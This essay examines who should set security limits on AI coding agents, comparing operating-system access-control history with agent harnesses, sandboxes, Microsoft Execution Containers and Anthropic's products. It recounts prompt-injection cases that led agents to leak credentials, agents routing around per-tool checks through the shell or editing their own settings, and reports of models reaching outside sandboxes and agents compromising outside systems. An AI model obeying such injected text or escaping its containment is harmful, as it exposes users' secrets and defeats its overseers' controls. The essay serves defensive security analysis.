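# Who should set the limits on AI agents: lessons from operating-system security defaults

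## What a security default is, and what AI agents change

A coding agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. An agent that a programmer starts on a laptop can usually read whatever the programmer can read, because desktop operating systems automatically give a program the access of the person who runs it. That includes private keys, the secret files that let anyone with a copy log in to a company's servers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can do, but by default even a sandboxed command can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The programmer Sophie Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, complained that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything on a machine except the password manager, the bank,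 a file of cloud credentials and a few stray keys.

That access results from decisions, most of them made long before AI agents existed. Operating-system vendors have spent more than twenty years revising such decisions, and have made many once-optional protections automatic. For agents, it is still unsettled who should decide: the lab that trains the model, the company that builds the product around it, or the vendor of the underlying operating system.

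### Default, option and mandate

A vendor can ship a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network connections, in three ways. If the firewall is off but users can turn it on, the protection is an option. If it is on but users can turn it off, the protection is a default. If it always runs and nobody can turn it off, the protection is a mandate. The firewall's code may be the same in all three cases, but the vendor's choice determines whether people who never open the settings are protected and whether everyone else can change the setting.

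A default is the setting that applies when nobody has changed anything, so even the optional firewall has a default, which is off. A vendor who "leaves it to the user" has still chosen the setting for everyone who doesn't choose one.

A protection is mandatory if the program it applies to cannot remove it, and the user either cannot remove it or can do so only with effort. If a user can turn off a firewall by editing a line in a file, any program the user runs can edit that line too, so the firewall restrains neither of them. Alpert describes people who start Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex with a flag that lets the agent run any command without asking. The approval prompts in those products are therefore defaults, because the user can turn them off with that one flag.

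### Why a program has its user's access

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open by themselves for anyone worthy. On Unix, for example, a program requests a file by name and presents no credential. They favour requiring a program to hold an unforgeable token, called a capability, for each thing it uses. A user could then give a text editor the token for only one document. Under ambient authority, the user can't restrict the editor this way because there are no tokens to withhold.

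The usual rules on desktops are also discretionary, meaning that a file's owner decides who may use it. Loscocco and Smalley's 2001 paper on SELinux, *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, argues that this arrangement is fundamentally inadequate. A discretionary system bases access only on who the user is and who owns the file, not on what the program is for or how trustworthy it is. Every program inherits all of its user's permissions and can even change the permissions on the user's files, which leaves no protection against malicious software. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the policy and the operating system applies it to every process, file and network connection. A web server can then reach only the data it needs, no matter who started it.

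A mandatory rule can still be useful on a personal laptop, where the user and the administrator are often the same person. In *The Inevitability of Failure*, Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) argue that this person has two roles, and that software started in the ordinary role does not get the administrator's powers. The rule therefore stops a program that the owner ran by mistake, even though the owner can change the rule after deliberately switching roles.

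Desktops ended up with the weaker arrangement partly because their protections come from shared computers, where the person to keep out was another user. User accounts do that well, but they do very little on a laptop with one user, because everything worth stealing is in the same account. Alpert notes that separate accounts would still act as a boundary, but in practice everyone does all their work under one.

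Apple and Google could impose strict rules on phone apps because, when they opened their app stores in 2008, there was little existing third-party software to break. Developers had to write for the new systems anyway, and they accepted confinement as a condition of entry. Android gives each app its own Linux user account, so the separation Linux already enforced between users also separates apps. Desktop vendors would have broken much of their customers' software by confining it. Those customers had decades' worth of editors, compilers, backup tools and scripts, written on the assumption that a program may open any of the user's files and start any other program. Commercial systems with mandatory controls existed by 1998, but none had become mainstream. Loscocco and colleagues attribute this to a fixed idea of what a mandatory policy had to be, which limited the market.

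A coding agent inherits this default and depends on it, because it works by running compilers and scripts that nobody confined. The phone is an imperfect model for confining agents, because a phone app can do its job mostly within its own files, while people want an agent precisely for work that crosses from one program to another.

### A model, a harness and an operating system

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, carries out its actions and applies permission rules. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In their example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions,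 descriptions of the tools, stored notes such as the user's location, and the request itself. The model responds with text that names a tool, here a weather service. The harness parses the text, calls the service, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model then calls for a file, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its limit on steps. When a step touches a file, the operating system checks the access as it would for any other program running under that user's account.

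Everything on that list reaches the model as a single text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that the model cannot tell apart the harness's instructions, the user's request, a tool's output and the contents of a file. An attacker can therefore try to give the agent orders by placing a sentence in a web page, email or source file that it will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, a comment in a downloaded project might contain an instruction to copy the private keys to some address. If the model complies, the harness runs the command with the user's access. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar agents, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

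Malware has always had this access. Loscocco and colleagues had also already warned that the distinction between data and code was vanishing, so that a person could let in hostile code just by opening a document. But a user who finds malware on a laptop can delete it. An agent is a legitimate program from a known company, and the user wants it there, yet it can still carry out a stranger's instructions. Miller and colleagues describe the general case as a confused deputy, a program that holds authority from several sources and is manipulated into misusing it.

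Li and colleagues argue that agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years without the protections. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one inside deployed agents. Eleven had a full counterpart and 65 had none, and most of those 65 were protections. They counted only mechanisms inside the agent, so putting a sandbox around the whole agent does not improve the count. The reference to Ring 0 in their title is a little strong, because Ring 0 is the processor mode reserved for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and an agent under an ordinary account does not run there. That restriction does little to protect a laptop's owner, since the keys, mail and documents all belong to the ordinary account.

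### What makes a limit hold

A sandbox restricts a program's access to files, network connections and processes, whatever the program attempts. It has to cover both files and network because, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, an agent under an attacker's influence can send keys out through an open network, or use open file access to escape the sandbox and regain network access. Containment is attractive because it works without anyone having to know what caused a failure. Anthropic notes that credentials cannot leak from a sandbox they never entered, whether the cause would have been a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

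How can anyone tell whether such an enclosure deserves trust? The standard test comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to assume that some user with every right to be on the machine was hostile. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a checker that compares every access by any program with a list of what that user or program may do. It has to meet three requirements:

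- Nobody can tamper with it. If they can, its verdicts are worthless.
- Every access goes through it. A program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended. The supervisor was itself a poor candidate for the checker, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

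Many agents get their rules from the prompt, in sentences that tell the model what not to touch. Li and colleagues judge that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The practical reason, according to Pirch and colleagues, is that only the model enforces these rules, and text that arrives later can override them. An instruction may well make accidents rarer, but it doesn't limit what the agent can access.

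A checker that passes all three tests still needs a list, and somebody has to decide what happens to anything not on it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic answer in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, which they called fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A program gets no access unless a rule grants it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who also chaired Anderson's panel, and argue for it on the grounds that it makes mistakes easier to notice. In a large system, somebody will forget to list something. If the list grants access, a user who needs the forgotten item gets an error and complains, whereas if the list denies access, the item stays open and nobody notices in normal use.

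Claude Code's sandbox uses both kinds of rule. By default, it allows writing only in the current project's directory and its subdirectories, but it allows reading anywhere on the computer except for a list of denied locations. If a build tool writes somewhere unusual, the developer will find out within minutes, but a developer may never find out that credentials sit in a directory nobody thought to deny. Alpert's wish for everything except a few named secrets has the same weakness. A harness maker could still reasonably choose this approach, because a coding agent needs compilers and libraries from all over the disk, and a list of everything it may read would be long and often wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Another of those principles, least privilege, holds that a program should have only the access its job requires, but an agent's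 job depends on what the user asks for next.

The list and the checker can come from different people. In *HYDRA*, an account of an experimental operating system, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) wrote, "Protection is a mechanism; security is a policy." They wanted the core of the system to supply only the means of enforcement and to leave the complex decisions to whoever was in a position to make them. Claude Code's sandbox works this way, with Anthropic setting the policy and operating-system features enforcing it.

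Strongly enforced limits are not always the ones that users cannot loosen. According to a University of Vermont comparison of Claude Code's controls, updated in August 2026, users cannot restore access to a path that an administrator has denied through the managed permission rules, but the check runs inside Claude Code's own process. The comparison also covers the sandbox's file rules, which the operating system's kernel enforces whatever a command does, but users can widen what a command may read.

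### Who decides, and in what order

Three parties build the system that a user runs. The model lab trains the model and so influences what it tends to attempt. The harness maker builds the agent product and decides which tools the model gets and which actions need approval. The operating-system vendor supplies the platform on which all of this runs and the strongest means of enforcement. The administrator, who manages machines for an organisation, and the user then adjust what these three have shipped.

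These are roles, and one company may fill several. Anthropic trains Claude and makes Claude Code. Google trains the Gemini models, makes the agent Gemini CLI and supplies Android. OpenClaw, by contrast, is a harness whose users bring their own access to a model. A company that both trains a model and makes a harness still has to choose where to set a limit, because limits trained into a model and limits written into a harness fail in different ways.

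Someone who sets a default for an agent, or judges one, faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. What can the agent do now, if nobody changes a setting, and who decided that?
2. Which layer can actually enforce the limit: the model, the harness or the operating system?
3. Should a person approve each risky action, as with the approval prompts in Windows, or should the limit be fixed?
4. If the limit is to be mandatory, how can its maker introduce it without driving people to switch it off, as many did with SELinux?
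5. Which exceptions should exist, and who may use the off switch?
6. What do developers whose software breaks, and competitors who suspect the vendor's motives, deserve by way of an answer?
7. How would anyone find out whether the default reduced harm?
8. Which defaults should the lab, the harness maker and the operating-system vendor each set?

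## Checking what an agent may do by default and who decided it

An agent's maker can truthfully advertise a sandbox even if it is off on most users' machines. To judge a default, someone has to check a new installation before anyone changes the settings, and then find out which company chose those settings.

### Questions to ask of any agent

Buyers need to check separately what an agent can read, write and contact, because makers treat the three differently. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code launched with a rule that let it read files freely but made it ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. A buyer who asked only whether the product "needs permission" would have been told yes, and would not have learned that it could read files without asking.

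Restricting an agent to approved addresses only partly limits it, because it can do many things at one address. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own token, and it recommends treating approval of an address as permission for everything the agent can do there.

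Checking whether an agent can reach credentials means looking beyond files. Programs often receive keys through environment variables, which are values one program passes to another when starting it, so blocking a key file achieves little if the harness passes on the same key in a variable. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that asked Claude Code, among some ordinary setup steps, to send out a file of cloud credentials. Claude Code sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. An existing login is also a credential. A sandbox can stop a program from connecting to GitHub, where programmers store code, but CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) points out that it can't control what a logged-in account may change once connected.

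Do extensions and sub-agents get the same access? Many extensions are servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to tools and data. An MCP server on the user's machine is a separate program and may run outside the enclosure that holds the agent's commands, as it does in Claude Cowork. Anthropic moved these servers out of the product's virtual machine, partly because some of them had to work with databases on the user's computer, and now treats them like any other software that a user installs. Sub-agents are further runs of a model that the main agent starts for part of a job. How far the main agent trusts what they send back matters as well as what they can reach. Anthropic warns that a hostile web page gains influence if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's summary of it more than it would trust the page itself.

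The user and the administrator can change an agent's defaults, but sometimes a downloaded project can too. Claude Code used to read a project's settings file at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could put a command in that file that would run as soon as a programmer opened the project to review it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads the file.

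A tester can check most of this in a few minutes on a new user account, where no earlier choice has altered the settings. The tester puts a fake key in the home directory, then asks the agent to print it, read a file outside the project, and fetch a web page. It also helps to have the agent run a short script that attempts the same three things, because a model may decline to print something that looks like a key even when no limit exists. If the script fails as well, something outside the model blocked it.

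### Six products compared

The settings below applied on the dates given. Makers revise these products constantly, so the 2025 entries are only a starting point for a fresh check. Two rows mention Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a containment system that Microsoft announced in June 2026 in *Windows platform security for AI agents*.

| Product | Access with no setting changed | Sandbox on at first launch? |
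|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads freely; asks before writing, running commands or using the network (at launch, 2025) | No; the user had to turn it on (October 2025) |
| Codex CLI | Commands can read widely and write in the project folder, without network access (late 2025) | Yes, on macOS and Linux (late 2025) |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Asks before using a tool that can change files or run commands (late 2025) | No (late 2025); Microsoft reported that it had adopted MXC, without giving the first-launch setting (June 2026) |
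| Cursor | Commands that the user has not approved in advance can write in the project folder, without internet access (October 2025) | Yes, on macOS (October 2025) |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before changing files or running commands (late 2025) | No; the user had to turn it on (late 2025) |
| OpenClaw | Runs tools with the user's own access when its owner is the one giving instructions (early 2026) | No (early 2026); on Windows, its main components could run in MXC (June 2026) |

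By these dates, only Codex CLI and Cursor had made the sandbox a default. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI it was an option, and what protected a new user was a question on the screen. The difference shows after the user clicks "allow". With no sandbox running, an approved command has all of the user's access. Codex CLI's sandbox still let commands read keys, but gave them no network connection over which to send them. (Whatever a command prints still goes to the company that runs the model.)

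In each of the six products, the harness maker chose the default permissions. Users could then widen them, and most had a mode that removed the checks altogether.

### Anthropic's three designs

One company can reach different answers for different customers. Anthropic has three products that run code, and it built a different enclosure for each.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, never on the user's computer. The container uses gVisor, software that stands between a program and the server's kernel. Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own machines and keep customers isolated from each other, as it long has been for operators of shared computers. The drawback is that Claude can't open files on the user's disk or keep its own files after the session.

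Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine because it has to open files there. Anthropic thought it could rely on approval prompts because its typical user can read shell commands, knows which ones delete things, and already installs packages from strangers several times a week. Within weeks, users were approving commands without paying much attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and limits where commands can write, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run without it.

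Claude Cowork also works on the user's files, but Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's users to judge commands. Its example is a command that finds and deletes every temporary file under the current folder. An office worker who sees that command in a dialog can't tell it from one that deletes something important. Anthropic concluded that where an approval takes expertise the typical user lacks, the boundary should be absolute and always on.

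Anthropic therefore put Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux kernel, files and processes. Cowork uses the operating system's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, which is Apple's on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. On the user's disk, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user's passwords and keys stay outside it in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a limited token for the session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Folders can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

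In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. This proved impractical because whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left the code it runs inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network that this code can use. Companies also raised the problem that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic could offer them only event logs to collect afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

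The argument from expertise justifies the stronger limit for office workers better than the weaker one for programmers. Anthropic says that drift gets harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands, and that watching the agent is unlikely to work well once people run several at a time. The remaining reason for the weaker limit is practical. A full virtual machine takes time to start, while the sandbox adds little delay, and a programmer's compilers and other tools are already installed on the host.

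### How Microsoft Execution Containers work

Anthropic built its enclosures from existing operating-system components. Microsoft offers any developer a ready-made enclosure, MXC, which it released as a preview in June 2026 and as version 1.0 on 7 October 2026. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states the principle behind it: "An agent cannot be its own security authority."

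The announcement uses the example of an agent that has to update a website. It needs to change the site's code and to read the configuration of the live server, but it should never change that configuration. An agent with the user's full access might decide that editing the server is the quickest way to finish, and break the site. With MXC, the job runs like this:

1. The developer declares a policy, which lists the folders that the work may read, the folders it may change and the network connections it may make. The policy can also cover the clipboard and set a time limit. Here the site's code is writable and the server configuration is read-only.
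2. The developer's program passes the policy to MXC, which translates it into the controls of the machine at hand. The developer doesn't need to know how those controls work.
3. The program asks for a container. On a computer that an organisation manages, Windows first compares the request with a ceiling set by the administrator. It refuses a request that goes over the ceiling and returns enough information for the agent to adjust.
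4. The work starts inside the container, and the operating system checks what it tries to do. The policy sits outside the container, so neither the agent nor code that it writes can add a permission.
5. If the agent tries to edit the server configuration, the edit fails. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, the agent can then explain the problem, look for a safe alternative or, where the product supports it, ask a user or administrator to act.

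The developer also decides what goes into the container: only the code that the model writes, the plugins and tools, the harness, or the entire agent. Two products that both "use MXC" can therefore differ a great deal. If the container holds only generated code, the harness can still open any of the user's files with its own file-reading tool.

Microsoft planned several levels of isolation that use the same policy format. The lightest, process isolation, runs code in the user's own session but restricts its access to files and the network. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which have to respond quickly. Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session, with its own desktop and clipboard. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine isolated by the processor's hardware, and is meant for sensitive data or untrusted code. Linux containers are for agents whose tools require Linux.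 Microsoft also rents out whole Windows computers in its cloud for agents, so that a compromised agent damages only a disposable machine, and plans to bring these under MXC too. Micro-VMs, the strongest local option, were still experimental at the October release, according to CodeReport Global.

The same policy does not guarantee the same protection everywhere. According to Microsoft's project page, the preview of MXC on Windows could not yet exclude a particular folder from a wider permission or filter connections by destination. It therefore could not express the policy Alpert wanted, which was to allow access to everything except a few named secrets. Microsoft also warned that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive, and that nobody should treat any of them as a security boundary, meaning a limit that the vendor promises to fix if someone finds a way past it. That warning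 applied to the preview, but CodeReport Global still advises developers using the finished version to test the exact system and container type they will use.

### Does Windows require it?

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, from November 2026, says that developers choose how to contain their agents and administrators set the ceiling through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's computers. Windows compares the developer's choice with that ceiling when an agent asks for a container. This implies that an agent that never asks for one is not checked against the ceiling and runs like any other program, with the user's access.

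The list of supporters fits this reading. Two days after the general release, Millward listed Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that supported MXC, and Claude Code among those that would add support later. If Windows had required agents to use MXC, Claude Code would have stopped working on Windows.

Organisations have more power than home users, though less than it first appears. In June, Microsoft said that organisations could use Intune to require MXC isolation. The policies it was rolling out in mid-November covered only supported agents, starting with GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI. An administrator can let these agents work in a project folder but deny them access to a folder of credentials. For agents that the organisation doesn't want, Intune has a blunter policy, which cuts a computer off from company resources for as long as the unwanted program is installed,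 even when it isn't running. In preview, that policy can't select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, the main store of JavaScript code, although coding agents commonly come in these forms. To stop one of those agents, an administrator needs another tool, such as a rule about which programs may run.

On a home computer, the harness maker sets the default, and Windows enforces it if the maker asks. On a managed computer, the administrator can cap what the maker asks for, provided the agent uses MXC. Microsoft has not required agents to be confined to be allowed on the platform in either case, whereas Apple and Google did require this of phone apps.

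Even for an agent that uses MXC, the most an administrator allows may differ from what the agent can do by default. If the administrator permits network access but the harness maker doesn't request it, the container has none. If the maker requests everything the administrator permits, the agent gets all of it by default.

### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

When an agent runs under its user's account, Windows can't easily distinguish a file the agent deleted from one the user deleted. Session isolation deals with this by giving the agent its own account. This account is either local to the computer or from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, and Windows attributes everything done in the session to that account.

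With a separate account, the agent also has no access to the user's private files by default, and somebody has to grant it. The separate session prevents the agent from reading the user's clipboard, typing into the user's windows or putting up a fake dialog on the user's desktop.

Microsoft had earlier described a similar idea called Agent Workspace, in which an agent works on a parallel desktop while the user does something else. Microsoft first offered it as a private preview, with an agent ID that lets administrators audit the agent's actions separately from the user's. In the public test versions of late 2025, the feature was off until an administrator turned it on. The first MXC version of session isolation handled only agents that don't need to interact with a desktop. In October 2026, Microsoft still said that using Entra to tell an agent's activity from a person's was coming soon.

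Coding agents don't normally run under a separate account, either. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes agents running in the user's session, where Windows can tag their processes so that a log shows which actions were the agent's. The tags help investigators afterwards but don't reduce the agent's access. Here too, developers can choose to add containers for the agent's tools and code.

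Windows controls extensions separately, through a register of the connectors that agents use to reach apps and files. It sends the connectors' traffic through a proxy that can ask for consent, record activity and enforce limits. Microsoft set the default policy, which requires MCP servers to meet the company's security standard but covers only connectors in the register. Users can still install an MCP server directly in a harness such as Claude Code.

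### macOS, Linux and Android

On macOS and Linux, agent sandboxes use tools that predate agents. Claude Code and MXC both rely on Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and on bubblewrap, a small Linux tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the system. macOS enforces the limits set through Seatbelt, but Apple has for years marked the command that starts a program under it as deprecated, so harness makers should not count on that command remaining available.

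macOS does have one default that affects agents, although Apple designed it for ordinary apps. Since 2019 it has asked the user before an app opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder. When an agent runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands, macOS treats the request as coming from the terminal app. A programmer who gave the terminal access years ago has therefore already given it to every agent started there. The folder where programmers usually keep their private keys isn't among the protected ones.

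Linux leaves more to whoever sets up the machine. Bubblewrap may not be installed, and in the preview of MXC the user had to supply it before the default container would work. Landlock, a kernel feature, also lets an ordinary program give up access for itself and anything it starts, without an administrator's help. Codex CLI used it in 2025. As with MXC, the program has to turn the limit on, so the harness maker again decides whether there is one.

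Android confines every app, including an agent's, so an agent needs a way to act in other apps. Android 16, released in 2025, introduced AppFunctions, which lets an app publish specific actions, such as creating a note, for an assistant to call. The assistant needs a special permission to call them, and it can't use AppFunctions for actions the app's developer hasn't published. Google thus made no actions available by default, and each developer decides which to publish.

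Organisations can also use Intune on Android phones and iPhones to restrict copying and pasting out of an AI app or saving work files to personal storage. These limits apply only to apps whose makers have built in support for them, as the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot had by November 2026.

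## Choosing a layer that can enforce the limit

Suppose a coding agent sends a programmer's cloud credentials to an attacker. The model produces text that names a tool and a command. The harness parses the text and starts the command, which uses the operating system to open the credentials file and then a network connection. If the harness runs its commands in a virtual machine, the data must also leave that machine. Any of these four layers could enforce a limit. The higher layers generally have more information about why the agent is acting, while the lower ones can more reliably restrict what it does.

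### The model

The model layer has access to the whole conversation, including the user's request and whatever page or file the agent has just read. This makes it the best place to notice that a setup guide contains an unnecessary request for cloud keys. However, the model can block the theft only by declining to write the command. Labs train models to do that, and they add classifiers, programs that scan text for signs of an attack.

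An attacker who plants instructions in a web page now usually fails on the first try. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once a little under 10% of the time, so adapting seems to have gained the attacker nothing beyond the extra attempts. This is a good result for the training, but it is less reassuring for a default that covers millions of machines, because someone who hides a hostile comment in a popular software package gets far more than a hundred attempts.

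Those rates are for hostile text that arrives from outside. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted the text in, and Claude Code sent the credentials almost every time. Anthropic's model-layer defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user was the one asking, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script. Its conclusion is that only limits in the environment hold in such a case: a network filter that refuses the upload whatever the intent, and a file rule that keeps the credentials folder out of reach. (When staff later posted the working prompt in the company's chat to discuss it, someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat.)

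Newer models are much better at avoiding a different failure, in which an agent takes a shortcut to finish its job without any attacker involved. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests for this in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each scenario sets a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they seldom went on to misbehave. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), puts the rate at which models used what they found without reasonable authorisation at 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better, but it suspects that training on tasks with explicit boundaries played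 a part.

One of the easiest measures in that test was to describe the sandbox and its rules in the prompt and tell the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%. A rule in a prompt meets none of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but it presumably worked here because nobody in these scenarios was writing text to override it. A harness maker would be foolish to omit such instructions or to rely on them against an attacker.

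The size of the improvement is also a little uncertain, because models increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on the model gives almost no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

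### The harness

The harness has the tool's name, the exact command, the user's settings and the task that led to the request. The layers below it have no way to connect the command to anyone's request. The harness can refuse the call, ask a person, withhold the tool, or start the command without the keys it would normally get.

A harness can block an action only on the routes where its maker added a check. Li and colleagues tested their comparison of agents with operating systems in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all run in isolated containers with the same model. The access checks were tied to individual tools, so an agent could often get round one by using another tool. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell instead. Similarly, Claude Code and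 Gemini CLI check the address when the agent uses their own web-fetching tools, but not when it runs a shell command. This is the gap that matters for the stolen credentials, because one shell command can both read a file and send it. Codex CLI's normal modes did have an operating-system sandbox behind them, but with permission checks switched off, shell commands could write outside the project folder under all three.

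The experiments also showed how easily someone could mistake an agent's usual behavior for an enforced limit. Given the same network task and model, the agent contacted an internal machine in five of five runs under Codex CLI, one of five under Gemini CLI and none under Claude Code. The model never tried to contact the machine under Claude Code, so Claude Code hadn't blocked anything. Li and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools that each harness supplies, which its maker could change in the next release.

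Even a harness that asks for approval before every dangerous command depends on its maker's list of which commands are dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and other institutions, describes an attack that exploited a mistake in Claude Code's list. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted a common network diagnostic. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that command. In all eleven real attacks on agents that the paper analyses, information flowed somewhere it should not have gone.

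An agent may also be able to alter the harness itself. With permission checks off, all three agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files, although the experiment didn't establish that the changes took effect. All three harnesses also accepted a forged record in a saved session as something the user had typed. Sub-agents had the same ability to write outside the project folder as the agent that started them, so delegating a task did not narrow access.

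Some makers have a second model judge each action before it runs. Anthropic's version for Claude Code, called auto mode, stops about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Li and colleagues tested the judges in Claude Code and Codex CLI by feeding them broken or missing replies, and both correctly blocked the action every time. They did not test whether an attacker could fool the judges. The text that a judge reads comes partly from the agent, so an attacker who steers the agent may also be able to influence the judge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that nobody can specify exactly what such a judge will allow, so nobody can prove that it will enforce a given rule.

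These experiments are small, covering one model, particular product versions and runs without a person present. A result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Still, the verdict changed for only two of the 25 mechanisms that Li and colleagues tested. Both went from missing to "degraded", their term for a function whose protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route bypasses. They consider degraded mechanisms the most dangerous because the system looks protected. This category includes 26 of the 116 mechanisms in their comparison.

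### The operating system

When a command runs, the operating system has information about the process, user account, file path and network address, but not the reasons for the command. It can block access to the credentials file or block the connection, and the block applies equally to the shell, a script the agent has just written and any program that either of them starts. The block would also have stopped the phishing exercise, because it applies regardless of who wanted the upload.

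Pirch and colleagues tried sixteen attacks on four open-source agents: OpenClaw, a security-focused alternative called IronClaw, a deliberately small agent called Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox. They observed the results from the kernel, so they did not have to trust the agent's own account of what it had done, and they counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials. None of the agents stopped everything. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, fell to all sixteen attacks. The one closest to the theft described here, collecting credentials stored on the machine, worked against OpenClaw and failed against the other three. (Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and Pirch and colleagues turned it on, as its documentation recommends.)

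A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, but eleven attacks still succeeded against it. Most of them, such as reading another user's conversations, didn't need to leave the sandbox. All four agents could also be induced to send messages to people they had no reason to contact. An agent that can't open the credentials file may well hold some other secret, which it could send out through a chat service it is allowed to use.

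Programs outside the sandbox can also let an agent get around its limits if they act on the agent's behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and evaluation, with some of the model's safeguards disabled. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through a shared service. They used that service to communicate between sandboxes and make outside requests, so blocking direct connections did little to contain them. Without direction from an outside attacker, they then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

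Careless configuration seems to be a more common problem than a broken sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of the company's recent internal evaluations that found models making use of various misconfigured sandboxes. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary in the evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling. However, during external testing, an Anthropic partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

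### The virtual machine

A virtual machine can prevent the first half of the theft, reading the credentials, by not containing the file. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, so a command running inside it cannot open them. The host computer can observe and restrict only what crosses the virtual machine's boundary, which means shared folders and network traffic. It can share a folder as read-only, refuse a connection or shut down the virtual machine.

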